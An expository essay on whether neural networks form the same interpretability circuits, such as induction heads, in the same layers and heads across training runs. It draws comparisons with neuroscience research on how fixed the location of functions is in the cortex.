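# Whether Neural Networks Learn the Same Circuits in the Same Places Across Training Runs

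## What it means for two models to have the same circuit in the same place

A neural network's weights start as random numbers. Training the same network again on the same data, but from different random numbers, usually produces a model that performs about as well as the first. The second model could still work differently inside, or work the same way but with its parts in different positions. Researchers study these possibilities in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internal computations behind a model's behavior.

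Researchers often find the few components of one trained model that produce some ability and publish their locations. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small language model and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Those locations describe the result of one training run, a complete training from the model's starting weights. Trott asks what a reader should expect to find in the same locations if someone trains the model again.

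### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on this question comes from transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It converts each token to a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Small research models have six or twelve layers, while GPT-3 has 96.

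Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the running vector at each text position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. At any one position:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its neurons

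Only attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes two short vectors at every position, a query q and a key k. Position t draws on position s in proportion to exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, so a closer match between query and key gives stronger attention. The head adds a transformed copy of the stream at s to the stream at t. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The neurons form the other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately.

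A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the seed's effects by training five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, nine more times each, which made ten runs per size. Architecture, training settings, code and text collection stayed the same. The seed changed the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences also differ between runs.

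A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for image models, where the circuits consisted of features, such as a curve detector, and the weights between them. In transformers the components may also be whole attention heads or MLP layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit broadly enough to cover both.

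### A worked example: the induction circuit

The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated text, using two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the model should predict "sat".

1. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the position before it. At "sat" it adds information about "cat" to the stream. The stream there now contains the token itself and also a mark to the effect that the preceding token was "cat".
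2. The later one, the induction head, computes its keys from these marks and its queries from the current token. At the second "cat", the query matches the key at "sat", because the mark for "cat" is there.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "sat", copies it forward, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

After the model produces "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text.

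The order of the two heads matters. The vector at "sat" initially contains no information about "cat", so a head at the second "cat" has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the circuit needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The architecture doesn't otherwise determine where the circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that any pair of heads in different layers can form it. A model with three layers and one head in each has three possible induction circuits. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. That makes 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads for each, or 9,504 possible locations for the circuit.

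Neither the definition of an induction head nor the test of what it contributes specifies a layer or head number. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it makes that token more likely as output. They tested what these heads contribute by ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model can no longer do. Small models without their induction heads lost much of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

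### Four kinds of location

"The same place" can mean the same absolute layer, counted from the input, or the same relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. It can also mean the same index, which is a component's number within its layer, such as head 5. Or it can mean the same direction in activation space, which is the combination of numbers in the residual stream that represents a piece of information, such as "cat".

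Suppose two models of different depth both have a working induction circuit. (The models are invented.)

| | Model A, 8 layers | Model B, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | layer 3, head 2 | layer 3, head 7 |
| Its relative depth | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Induction head | layer 4, head 5 | layer 8, head 5 |
| Its relative depth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mark for "cat" in the stream | mostly in one number | spread over hundreds of numbers |

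If we count layers from the input, the previous-token heads are in the same place in both models, but the induction heads are not. Relative depth gives the opposite result. The two measures always agree for two runs of one architecture, because both runs have the same number of layers, but they can disagree when researchers compare a small model with a large one.

The four coordinates are not equally important. Both induction heads have index 5 by coincidence. Head 5 is no nearer to head 4 than to head 1, and renumbering the heads in a layer, along with their weights, would not change anything the model computes (permutation symmetry). The layer matters because a head in layer 4 can read only what the input and layers 1 to 3 have put into the stream.

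Directions in the residual stream are also arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. So the contrast in the table's last row need not reflect any difference in what the two models do. Neurons inside an MLP cannot be rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. This makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit, as Barez and colleagues explain, although its number is arbitrary.

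A circuit's location may also depend on the stage of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion parameters each. Of the heads that filled this role either when it first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both points. In OLMo, this was because later heads joined the early ones. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had lost the function by the end of training. Anyone comparing two runs therefore has to specify which stage of training they are comparing.

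### When two circuits count as the same

If addresses can differ this much, we need another criterion for whether two models have the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws on neurophysiology. Individual brains differ, but researchers can generalize about types of cell by comparing their gene expression, connections or firing over time. Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond.

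Components correspond on the functional axis if they do the same job, wherever they are in the network. They correspond on the developmental axis if they form at similar points in training, such as after two billion tokens. The positional axis covers absolute layer and relative depth. The relational axis covers how components interact, as when an induction head uses information supplied by a previous-token head. The configurational axis, the least explored of the five, concerns whether components with the same function occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

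Two models can match on one of these axes and differ on another. They can also match on one claim and differ on a more specific claim about the same axis. The invented models A and B match on function and on the basic relation, since one head feeds the other in both models. But only in A is the induction head in the layer immediately after the previous-token head.

Trott mostly accepts the objection that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same. He considers function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis, because in evolutionary biology different systems often reach the same goal or perform the same computation in different ways. If sameness also required a matching index, an engineer could give a model "different" circuits by relabeling its heads, without changing any output.

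Trott treats the remaining axes as extra evidence. If two circuits do the same job, there is more reason to think they share a mechanism when they also form at the same time and lie at a similar depth. Disagreement between the axes is informative too. In his measurements, previous-token heads formed at very consistent times but in much less consistent places.

This seems right, but it relies on "function", which is harder to pin down than a layer number because it depends on how finely one describes it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from others that copy whole words made up of several tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Suppose one run has a token-level head in layer 6 and another run has a word-level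 head there. The two runs have the same function in the same layer if we describe both heads as continuing repeated text, but not if we distinguish copying tokens from copying words.

Two models can perform a task equally well using different components, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they have the same circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate at completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, by replacing the heads' activity with activity from a different sentence and checking whether the output changed to match. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each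 of the other five needed two. With a stricter threshold, some of those five needed two heads and others needed three, even though they differ only in seed.

Researchers can compare mechanisms without using addresses such as head numbers. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They alter components outside a model's circuit to produce variants that still work in the same way. They then check whether the variants' internal representations are as similar to the other model's as to the original's, allowing for linear transformations. On the sentence-completion task above, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 across the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier studies had found by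 hand that the two families use different circuits for this task, so the method recovered a known difference.

### Universality of function and universality of place

The universality hypothesis holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed it as the last of three deliberately speculative claims. They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks with different architectures. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

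Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. The weak form holds that models share general principles but implement them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They tested this on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, for example by finding the single reshuffling of five objects that has the same effect as two given reshufflings in a row. The networks consistently learned to convert both inputs to matrices, multiply the matrices and read the answer off the product. But each group has several suitable families of matrices, and which families the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied between runs. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling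 evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

The terms have since shifted slightly. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality to mean that their internal representations converge too. They count recurring circuits as support for the weak form, although under the 2023 wording, identical circuits in every model would count as strong universality. They consider the evidence for strong universality weaker and recent results on it fragile. The weak form has better support under either set of definitions.

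Neither form of universality implies that a circuit will be in the same place in every run. Even if strong universality held without exception and every run produced an identical induction circuit, its induction head could be head 2 of its layer in one run and head 7 in the next. The circuit could also be in a different pair of layers and work the same way, provided that the previous-token head still came first. Conversely, two runs can have quite different functions at the same layer and head position. Establishing that a circuit is universal therefore gives researchers a reason to look for it in the next model, but they still have to find out where it is.

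In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. Because every run starts from different random weights, there is also the question of which parts of a circuit's location could just as well have been different, and what determines the rest. Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about the brain since long before transformers existed. Some held that any intact part of a brain region can take over the work of any other part (equipotentiality), while others held that inputs and wiring limit what each area can learn to do.

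## What neuroscience found about function and place in the brain

Different areas of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, do different work, and they lie in much the same places in nearly everyone. Visual cortex is at the back of the head, for example, and the main area for touch runs across the top. Neuroscientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how strict this arrangement is. They disagree about whether a piece of cortex could have learned a different function if the brain had developed differently, and whether it can take over a function that another piece has already learned.

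### Lashley's lesion experiments

In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz published a study of cats he had trained to escape from a puzzle box. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that the cats lost the skill when he removed frontal cortex, but some relearned it quickly, so other parts of the brain must have been able to do similar work. Franz later taught his surgical technique to Karl Lashley, who trained many rats on mazes and other tasks and removed different parts of their cortex.

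Lashley's most influential data came from a maze with eight blind alleys. Thomas quotes the procedure in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (1970). Each rat ran the maze five times a day until it made ten runs in a row without an error. After a ten-day break it relearned the maze to the same standard, which gave Lashley a baseline for normal forgetting. He then removed part of its cortex, waited another ten days, and counted its errors as it relearned the maze, for up to 150 runs.

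Rats that had lost less than 10 percent of their cortex showed no significant loss of the habit, and serious loss was rare below 15 percent. With larger lesions, the damage to the habit depended on how much cortex Lashley had removed and seemingly not on where. Lesions also hurt performance more on hard mazes. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley report that the difficulty of mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys rose in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for intact rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for rats with lesions.

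Lashley drew two principles from these results. The first, equipotentiality, is that any intact part of a region can do the work of the others. The second, mass action, is that damage reduces the efficiency of a complex function in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone found that the learning rate in the eight-alley maze depended on the sixth power of the amount of intact cortex. If the rate is proportional to that power, a rat that has lost a fifth of its cortex learns at about 26 percent of the normal speed (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

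Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, called specialization in the cortex an indisputable fact. He had trained rats to choose between a bright and a dark alley, and they lost this habit only if he damaged the main visual area. But within that area, the amount of practice they needed to relearn it was closely proportional to the size of the lesion. So equipotentiality could hold across the whole cortex for one task and only inside a single area for another.

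Lashley and Wiley later collected the correlations between lesion size and loss of performance from many such experiments. A correlation near 1 means larger lesions reliably did more harm, and a correlation near 0 means size made no difference.

| Task | Cortex damaged | Correlation with lesion size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a maze with eight blind alleys | any part | 0.86 |
| Learning a maze with three blind alleys | any part | 0.65 |
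| Learning a maze with one blind alley | any part | 0.30 |
| Relearning a choice between light and dark that the rat knew before surgery | visual | 0.72 |
| Learning a choice between light and dark for the first time after surgery | visual | 0.08 |
| Seeing fine detail and patterns | visual | none apparent |

Most of the correlations in their full collection were either below 0.10 or above 0.50. Mass action therefore applies to some tasks but is not a general law of the cortex. The two light-dark results differ sharply, even though the task and the damaged area are the same. Rats that had learned the choice before surgery needed more practice to relearn it if their lesions were larger, but lesion size made almost no difference in rats that first learned it after surgery.

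The main objection to Lashley's reading of the maze data is that a rat can use touch, smell, hearing and vision together to find its way through a maze. Suppose that each sense supports the habit through its own precisely located connections. A small lesion anywhere will remove a few of these connections and a large one will remove many, so the loss will grow with the size of the lesion and depend little on its position. Lashley found this pattern, so his results are consistent with every part of the habit having a fixed location. W. W. Norton's history also raises the possibility that the brain stores each memory in several places.

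Lashley had an answer to the simplest version of this objection. Blinding a trained rat did not disturb its maze habit, but removing the visual area did, even in rats that had been blind throughout training. The visual area must therefore contribute something to the habit besides vision. This does not show that it contributes the same thing as every other area, as equipotentiality requires.

The data also contained more evidence of location than Lashley had noticed. Thomas regrouped the rats by the position of their lesions. Among those that had lost between 11.6 and 14.9 percent of their cortex, the rats with damage to the parietal region, toward the back and top of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery than before. Four rats with lesions of similar size but little or no parietal damage did not. Some rats made few errors despite losing as much as 31 percent of their cortex,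 and their parietal region was largely intact. These groups are very small. The amount of damage also mattered, since five rats with parietal lesions of under 5 percent showed no deficit. Thomas and Weir (1975) later tested the idea with new lesions in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*. They found that damage to the parietal region or to one of two frontal areas impaired memory of the maze, while damage to the other frontal area did not.

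In the most extreme statement of his view, Lashley imagined slicing off the cortex, turning it back to front and letting the severed fibers reconnect at random. He expected little disturbance to behavior, although the subject might need reeducation. The reeducation matters because relearning a function is different from having been able to perform it all along. A trained artificial network would fail at once if someone reconnected its units at random. If further training repaired it, this would show only that the units could learn the function in their new positions.

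### From uniform cortex to constrained specialization

Lashley studied adult animals that had already learned a task, while later theories concentrated on how areas acquire their functions. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, with the same layers, cell types and patterns of connection. He proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation. On this view, visual cortex is visual because of what it connects to, and the same tissue would process sound if it received signals from the ears.

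This view still allows functions to develop in the same places across individuals, because Mountcastle accepted that genes specify how regions connect. If the eyes send their signals to the same patch of cortex in every member of a species, identical learning mechanisms will produce visual cortex in the same place every time.

Developmental biologists disagreed about how much the early cortex is already divided before those signals arrive. In 1988, Pasko Rakic proposed that the cells that give rise to cortical neurons already carry a map of the future areas, which he called a protomap. New neurons keep their relative positions as they move outward along guiding fibers, so they transfer the map to the cortex. Dennis O'Leary argued in 1989 that the cortex starts as a protocortex, a much more uniform sheet that incoming nerve fibers divide into areas. He and Bradley Schlaggar later transplanted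 pieces of embryonic visual cortex in rats to the area that normally receives signals from the whiskers, and the pieces developed the clusters of cells typical of that area.

Genes and incoming signals both help set the border between association cortex and the sensory and motor areas. *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) describes a study by Nenad Sestan's group at Yale of gene activity in the developing cortex of several species. One genetic program starts near the front and side ends of the cortex and spreads inward. It promotes association cortex, the regions involved in abstract thought and other complex functions. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, then start a competing program that creates sensory and motor areas within this territory. In mice that lacked the structures connecting the thalamus to these areas, association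 cortex expanded.

Reading is a useful test for theories of this kind because writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it. Yet the area that responds strongly to written words is in nearly the same part of the left hemisphere in readers of very different scripts. To explain this, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that a new cultural skill takes over cortex whose existing function is close to what the skill needs, a theory they called neuronal recycling. Reading needs an area that can distinguish small shapes and is well connected to language areas, and few places in the brain meet both requirements.

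Neuronal recycling is a clear example of constrained specialization, the idea that a brain area can learn various functions within limits set by its inputs, connections and built-in properties. The genome doesn't specify a location for reading, but a learned function can still form in a predictable place if the surrounding architecture is the same in each brain.

### Ferrets with rewired brains

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested directly how inputs influence the cortex. In newborn ferrets, they redirected nerve fibers from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. This part still sent its signals to auditory cortex, which the researchers had not touched. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. Like visual cortex, it contained patches of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, and its internal connections had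 also come to resemble those of visual cortex.

Laurie von Melchner, Sur and colleagues showed in 2000 that the ferrets could use this pathway. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets still recognized light after the researchers damaged the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could still detect sound but mostly stopped recognizing light on the opposite side of their field of view.

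Visual processing had therefore formed where it does not normally occur. The route from the auditory thalamus to auditory cortex had not changed, and neither had the general plan of the cortical circuit. According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), auditory and visual cortex share this plan. Signals from the thalamus arrive in the fourth of the six cortical layers, local connections amplify them, and inhibition between neighbors sharpens the response. Nobody has shown that the same would happen if the eye's signals went to prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

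Makin and Krakauer use the ferrets to examine a broader claim, that brain tissue can acquire a new function when another part fails or stops receiving input. Neuroscientists usually call this reorganization. Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for it:

1. The area receives an input that it does not normally receive, or produces a new output if it is a motor area.
2. It performs a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain.
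3. The new input and computation contribute to behavior.

They argue that even the ferrets do not clearly meet all three. The input was new, though only because of surgery, and so was the map of line angles. But the behavioral test only required the ferrets to detect light, which an animal could do without telling line angles apart. The original researchers had suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

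This is a fair point about the behavioral test, but it does less to explain the map. An auditory area developed a form of organization that auditory areas normally lack because its input had changed. Even if the cortex was applying a standard operation, the input determined the result. This is strong evidence that where input is sent matters a great deal in determining where a function is located.

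A stroke experiment in mice better illustrates what Makin and Krakauer think usually happens. Each of a mouse's whiskers has its own patch of cortex, called a barrel, but some cells in each barrel also respond to neighboring whiskers. Researchers destroyed one barrel and checked whether the surrounding barrels took over its function. They found no increase in the number of cells in those barrels that responded to the affected whisker. Cells that had responded to it before the injury became more responsive, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on the remaining one. A map that marks each barrel only by its strongest response could show this as a change of function, because it leaves out the weaker responses that existed before the injury.

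### Language after early damage to the left hemisphere

In most people, the left hemisphere of the brain handles more language processing than the right. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth still learn to speak normally. Brain scans of these children show language activity in the right hemisphere, in areas that mirror the usual language areas on the left.

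The right-hemisphere areas probably already had some role in language. Makin and Krakauer point out that they are also active during language tasks in healthy people, though more weakly. Some people with no brain damage use mainly the right hemisphere for language, and early damage to the right hemisphere can delay language development. One person born without a left temporal lobe processed language in right-hemisphere areas that are also active in a typical brain.

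Full recovery is also far from guaranteed. Most children who have a stroke this early develop lifelong problems with movement, thinking or other abilities. If any healthy tissue could take over any lost function, one would expect a newborn's brain to do much better than this. Adults whose left-hemisphere stroke destroys their language sometimes show the same shift to the right, but they recover much less. The mirror-image areas can evidently serve as an alternative location for language, but they do so more successfully if the damage comes early. (Language models also have components that can substitute for one another, although the evidence there comes from much faster interventions.)

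### Visual cortex in people who are blind

In people who have been blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to sound and touch. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two explanations. The first is that an area keeps its usual task but performs it on information from another sense. The second, the cognitively pluripotent hypothesis, is that cortex starts out able to support a wide range of functions, and what it learns depends on the signals that reach it during development.

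There is good evidence that many brain areas keep the same task in blind people, using information from hearing or touch instead of sight. An area that responds to moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. An area that sighted people use to recognize bodies becomes active when blind people recognize hands by touch. The sounds of different kinds of objects produce patterns in blind people's visual areas that resemble the patterns pictures of those objects produce in sighted people.

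Experiments on deaf cats provide causal evidence for the same principle. Researchers can temporarily switch off a small area of a cat's cortex by cooling it, much as interpretability researchers switch off an attention head. Makin and Krakauer describe an area of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Cooling it on one side left the vision of hearing cats intact, but three cats that had been deaf since shortly after birth almost completely lost the ability to locate visual targets on the opposite side. Cooling the primary auditory area had no such effect. Cooling a visual area disrupted the task in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory area contributed to vision in the deaf cats but did not replace the visual system.

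The evidence for the pluripotent account is harder to explain this way. In people born blind, parts of visual cortex respond more strongly to complex sentences than to simple ones, and to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Visual areas do not normally perform any obvious version of these tasks. Xiao and colleagues note that several of these responses are stronger or more specialized in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if early experience determines what the cortex learns.

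Makin and Krakauer doubt that these responses reveal a new function. Non-visual signals may reach visual cortex in everyone, and blindness may only amplify them. Much of the activity occurs in higher visual areas that also process touch and sound in sighted people. Some evidence suggests that the activity matters for behavior. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. But such pulses can affect distant parts of the brain. They also disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did, which Makin and Krakauer find suspicious because touch must remain essential for Braille.

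They also cite children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age twelve. The children could see some things immediately and even experienced familiar visual illusions. This is good evidence that their visual cortex had kept its original organization, but weaker evidence that it had acquired no other function in the meantime, because an area could add a function without losing the one it was prepared for.

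Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable standard for reorganization in the strict sense, and they do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation in visual cortex. But they object that stronger existing inputs do not seem enough to explain why the activity depends on the task and its difficulty. They still use "reorganization" for any change in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with.

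Studies of connectivity support parts of both accounts. Even in people born without eyes, the connections between visual areas reflect the layout of the visual field. Some higher visual areas also have much the same long-range connections in blind and sighted people. But visual cortex is more closely coupled to networks for language and cognitive control in blind people than in sighted people. This coupling would allow visual cortex to take on language and arithmetic without new anatomical pathways.

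Makin and Krakauer's position is hard to test because, whenever an area takes on an unexpected function, one can say afterward that it must have had the capacity for it. A test requires identifying the capacity in advance, for example by finding weak responses to complex sentences in sighted people's visual cortex. Researchers have found such overlaps between blind and sighted people in higher visual areas, but the question is still open for sentence structure and arithmetic. Both sides agree that an area's connections limit what it can come to do, and neither expects language to develop in an arbitrary part of the cortex.

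### Different maps with similar content

Injury and blindness show what happens when something unusual interferes with development. Comparing healthy people is closer to comparing several training runs of one network. It tests whether two brains that developed normally process the same information in the same places.

*Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2025) compared brain scans from 207 pairs of unrelated people who performed tasks such as moving parts of the body, gambling and remembering pictures. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and estimates the activity in each. Petre and colleagues grouped the voxels into 518 regions and measured two kinds of similarity within each region. Topographic similarity is high if a task activates the same voxels in both people. Representational similarity is high if tasks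 that produce similar patterns of activity in one person also produce similar patterns in the other, whichever voxels are involved.

An invented region with three voxels shows how the two can come apart.

| | Activity during a hand movement | Activity during a memory task | Distance between the two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 7.1 |
| Person 2 | (0, 0, 5) | (5, 0, 0) | 7.1 |

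Neither task activates the same voxel in both people, so their topographic similarity is zero. Yet the two tasks are equally easy to tell apart in both brains, because the distance between the patterns is the same. With more tasks there are more distances, and the full set of distances is the region's representational geometry. (Petre and colleagues used a version of distance that corrects for measurement noise.)

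*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, a 2026 preprint by Petre, Lindquist and Wager, reports that 414 people tended to have similar maps in sensory areas, while in association cortex their maps differed more but the geometry of their representations was more alike. Differences between people's maps were correlated with differences in geometry only in regions with strong architectural constraints, such as the heavily insulated sensory and motor areas. Elsewhere, two people could have quite different layouts and still encode similar information. The preprint draws a parallel with artificial networks, which start from random layouts and can learn similar representations if their architecture leaves enough freedom.

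The parallel has limits. Each voxel averages the activity of a very large number of neurons, so the result doesn't show whether individual neurons correspond. The geometry in the 2025 analysis came from only 23 task conditions, many of them very different from one another, so two brains could both separate gambling from moving a foot and still differ in many finer distinctions. Some of the variation between maps may also come from errors in aligning brains of different shapes.

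In 2025, Petre and colleagues proposed that the maps and the geometry have different origins. They compared identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic variation between people. From this they estimated heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. They concluded that topography is heritable but geometry is not, and that geometry is therefore learned.

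Petre and colleagues' figures do not support so sharp a contrast between topography and geometry. The estimated heritability was 0.04 for topography (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.01 for geometry (−0.02 to 0.05). Only the first interval excludes zero, but that does not show that the two estimates differ. The difference between them is 0.03, and if their errors are independent and roughly normal, its interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the true difference could be zero. Petre and colleagues also called topography highly heritable, but a heritability of 0.04 means that genes account for only an estimated 4 percent of the variation.

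The preprint makes a more careful claim, based on 394 twins, that representations are less heritable than topographies and are sensitive to the environment in which a person develops. The claim about environment is a change from 2025, when the group found no effect of a shared early environment. *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*, another version of the preprint by Petre, Lindquist and Wager, mentions only the difference in heritability. The finding that maps and geometry vary separately does not depend on these results, but the claim that genes set the map while learning sets the content needs stronger evidence.

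If content can be similar while its layout differs, researchers need a way to match brains that does not rely on anatomy. Hyperalignment is one such method. Two people watch the same film in a scanner, and the researcher records the activity of every voxel in a region at each moment. This gives a table X₁ for the first person and a table X₂ for the second, with one row per moment and one column per voxel. The researcher then looks for the rotation R that makes the tables as similar as possible:

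choose R to minimize ‖X₁R − X₂‖²

A rotation mixes the voxels of the first brain into new combinations but preserves all the distances between patterns. In the example above, it could move the first person's activity from voxel 1 to voxel 3 and from voxel 2 to voxel 1, and the two people's activity would then match exactly. The method would fail if the distances differed between the two people. Because a rotation of many voxels is very flexible, researchers have to test it on data they did not use to find it.

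In *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity in transmodal brain*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2024) aligned people's brains using activity recorded at rest, then predicted one person's responses to tasks from those of others. In sensory and motor areas, the best predictions came from stretching one brain's map to fit another's while keeping neighboring points together. In association areas, hyperalignment worked better. A map of one brain is therefore a good guide to another in sensory and motor areas but a poor one in association areas.

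In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin used hyperalignment to separate two kinds of heritable variation in scans of twins watching films: variation due to differences in layout, and variation that remains after alignment. This is a more direct way to study the two than comparing one heritability estimate with another.

### Why brains specialize in consistent places

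Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argued that the cortex acquires most of its circuitry through general-purpose learning, and cited the rewired ferrets as evidence. In a 2015 exchange on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why, in that case, the same functions appear in the same places across individuals and even species. An artificial network trained several times from different random weights assigns different roles to its hidden units each time, because the units of a layer are interchangeable. If the cortex were equally general, the commenter argued, its functions should be scattered differently in each person.

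Cannell replied that much of the pattern could be explained by where sensory input arrives. Primary visual cortex becomes visual because it receives visual input, and auditory cortex becomes auditory for the same reason. He added that long connections in the brain take up space and delay signals, so each function has a location that suits it best, whereas moving data around in a computer's memory makes little difference. Artificial networks of the time also had a fixed layout of modules, which he thought made them a poor comparison for how brains assign functions to areas.

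The commenter doubted that brains save much wiring, because the eyes are at the front of the head and visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that signals from the eyes go first to the thalamus, near the center of the brain, so moving visual cortex forward would not shorten the route from there.

Cannell's explanation works well for sensory areas, and the ferret experiments support it. It works less well for the commenter's best example, the consistent difference between left and right. The hemispheres are close to mirror images, so geography alone doesn't explain why language favors the left in most people. Some small initial bias must be responsible. Children can develop language on the right after an early stroke, which suggests that development can override this bias.

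The comparison with artificial networks also weakens Cannell's case less than it seems to. The units in a layer are interchangeable because they all receive the same inputs and send their outputs to the same places. Two areas of cortex have different inputs and different neighbors, so there is no reason to expect a general learning rule to affect them in the same way. Units in artificial networks also become less interchangeable if the designers penalize long connections.

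Several things therefore help to fix the place of a function in a brain:

- **Inputs.** A primary sensory area largely learns to process whatever the thalamus sends it, as the ferrets show.
- **Early gene activity.** Genes start to divide the cortex into regions and guide the fibers that connect them.
- **Long-range connections.** Reading forms where shape recognition has good access to language, and blindness changes which networks visual cortex works with most closely.
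- **Local circuitry.** An area can more easily adopt a function that resembles its usual one, such as locating a target by sight instead of by sound.
- **Wiring costs.** Short connections save space and time, although it is hard to say how much of the brain's layout this explains.
- **Timing.** A function can move more successfully to another suitable area if the damage occurs early in life.

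## Why a component's number within its layer is arbitrary

The neurons in one layer of an artificial network all have the same possible connections, unlike areas of cortex. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore does not change what the network computes.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show this. Suppose both read the inputs x₁ and x₂, and each outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative:

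neuron 1 = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

neuron 2 = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

output = 5 × neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

For the input (2, 1), the neurons produce 3 and 5, and their output weights are 5 and −2, so the output is 15 − 10 = 5. If the neurons are swapped, they produce 5 and 3, their output weights become −2 and 5, and the output is still −10 + 15 = 5. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too. The output weights have to be swapped along with the input weights, because swapping only the input weights would change the output to 5 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 19.

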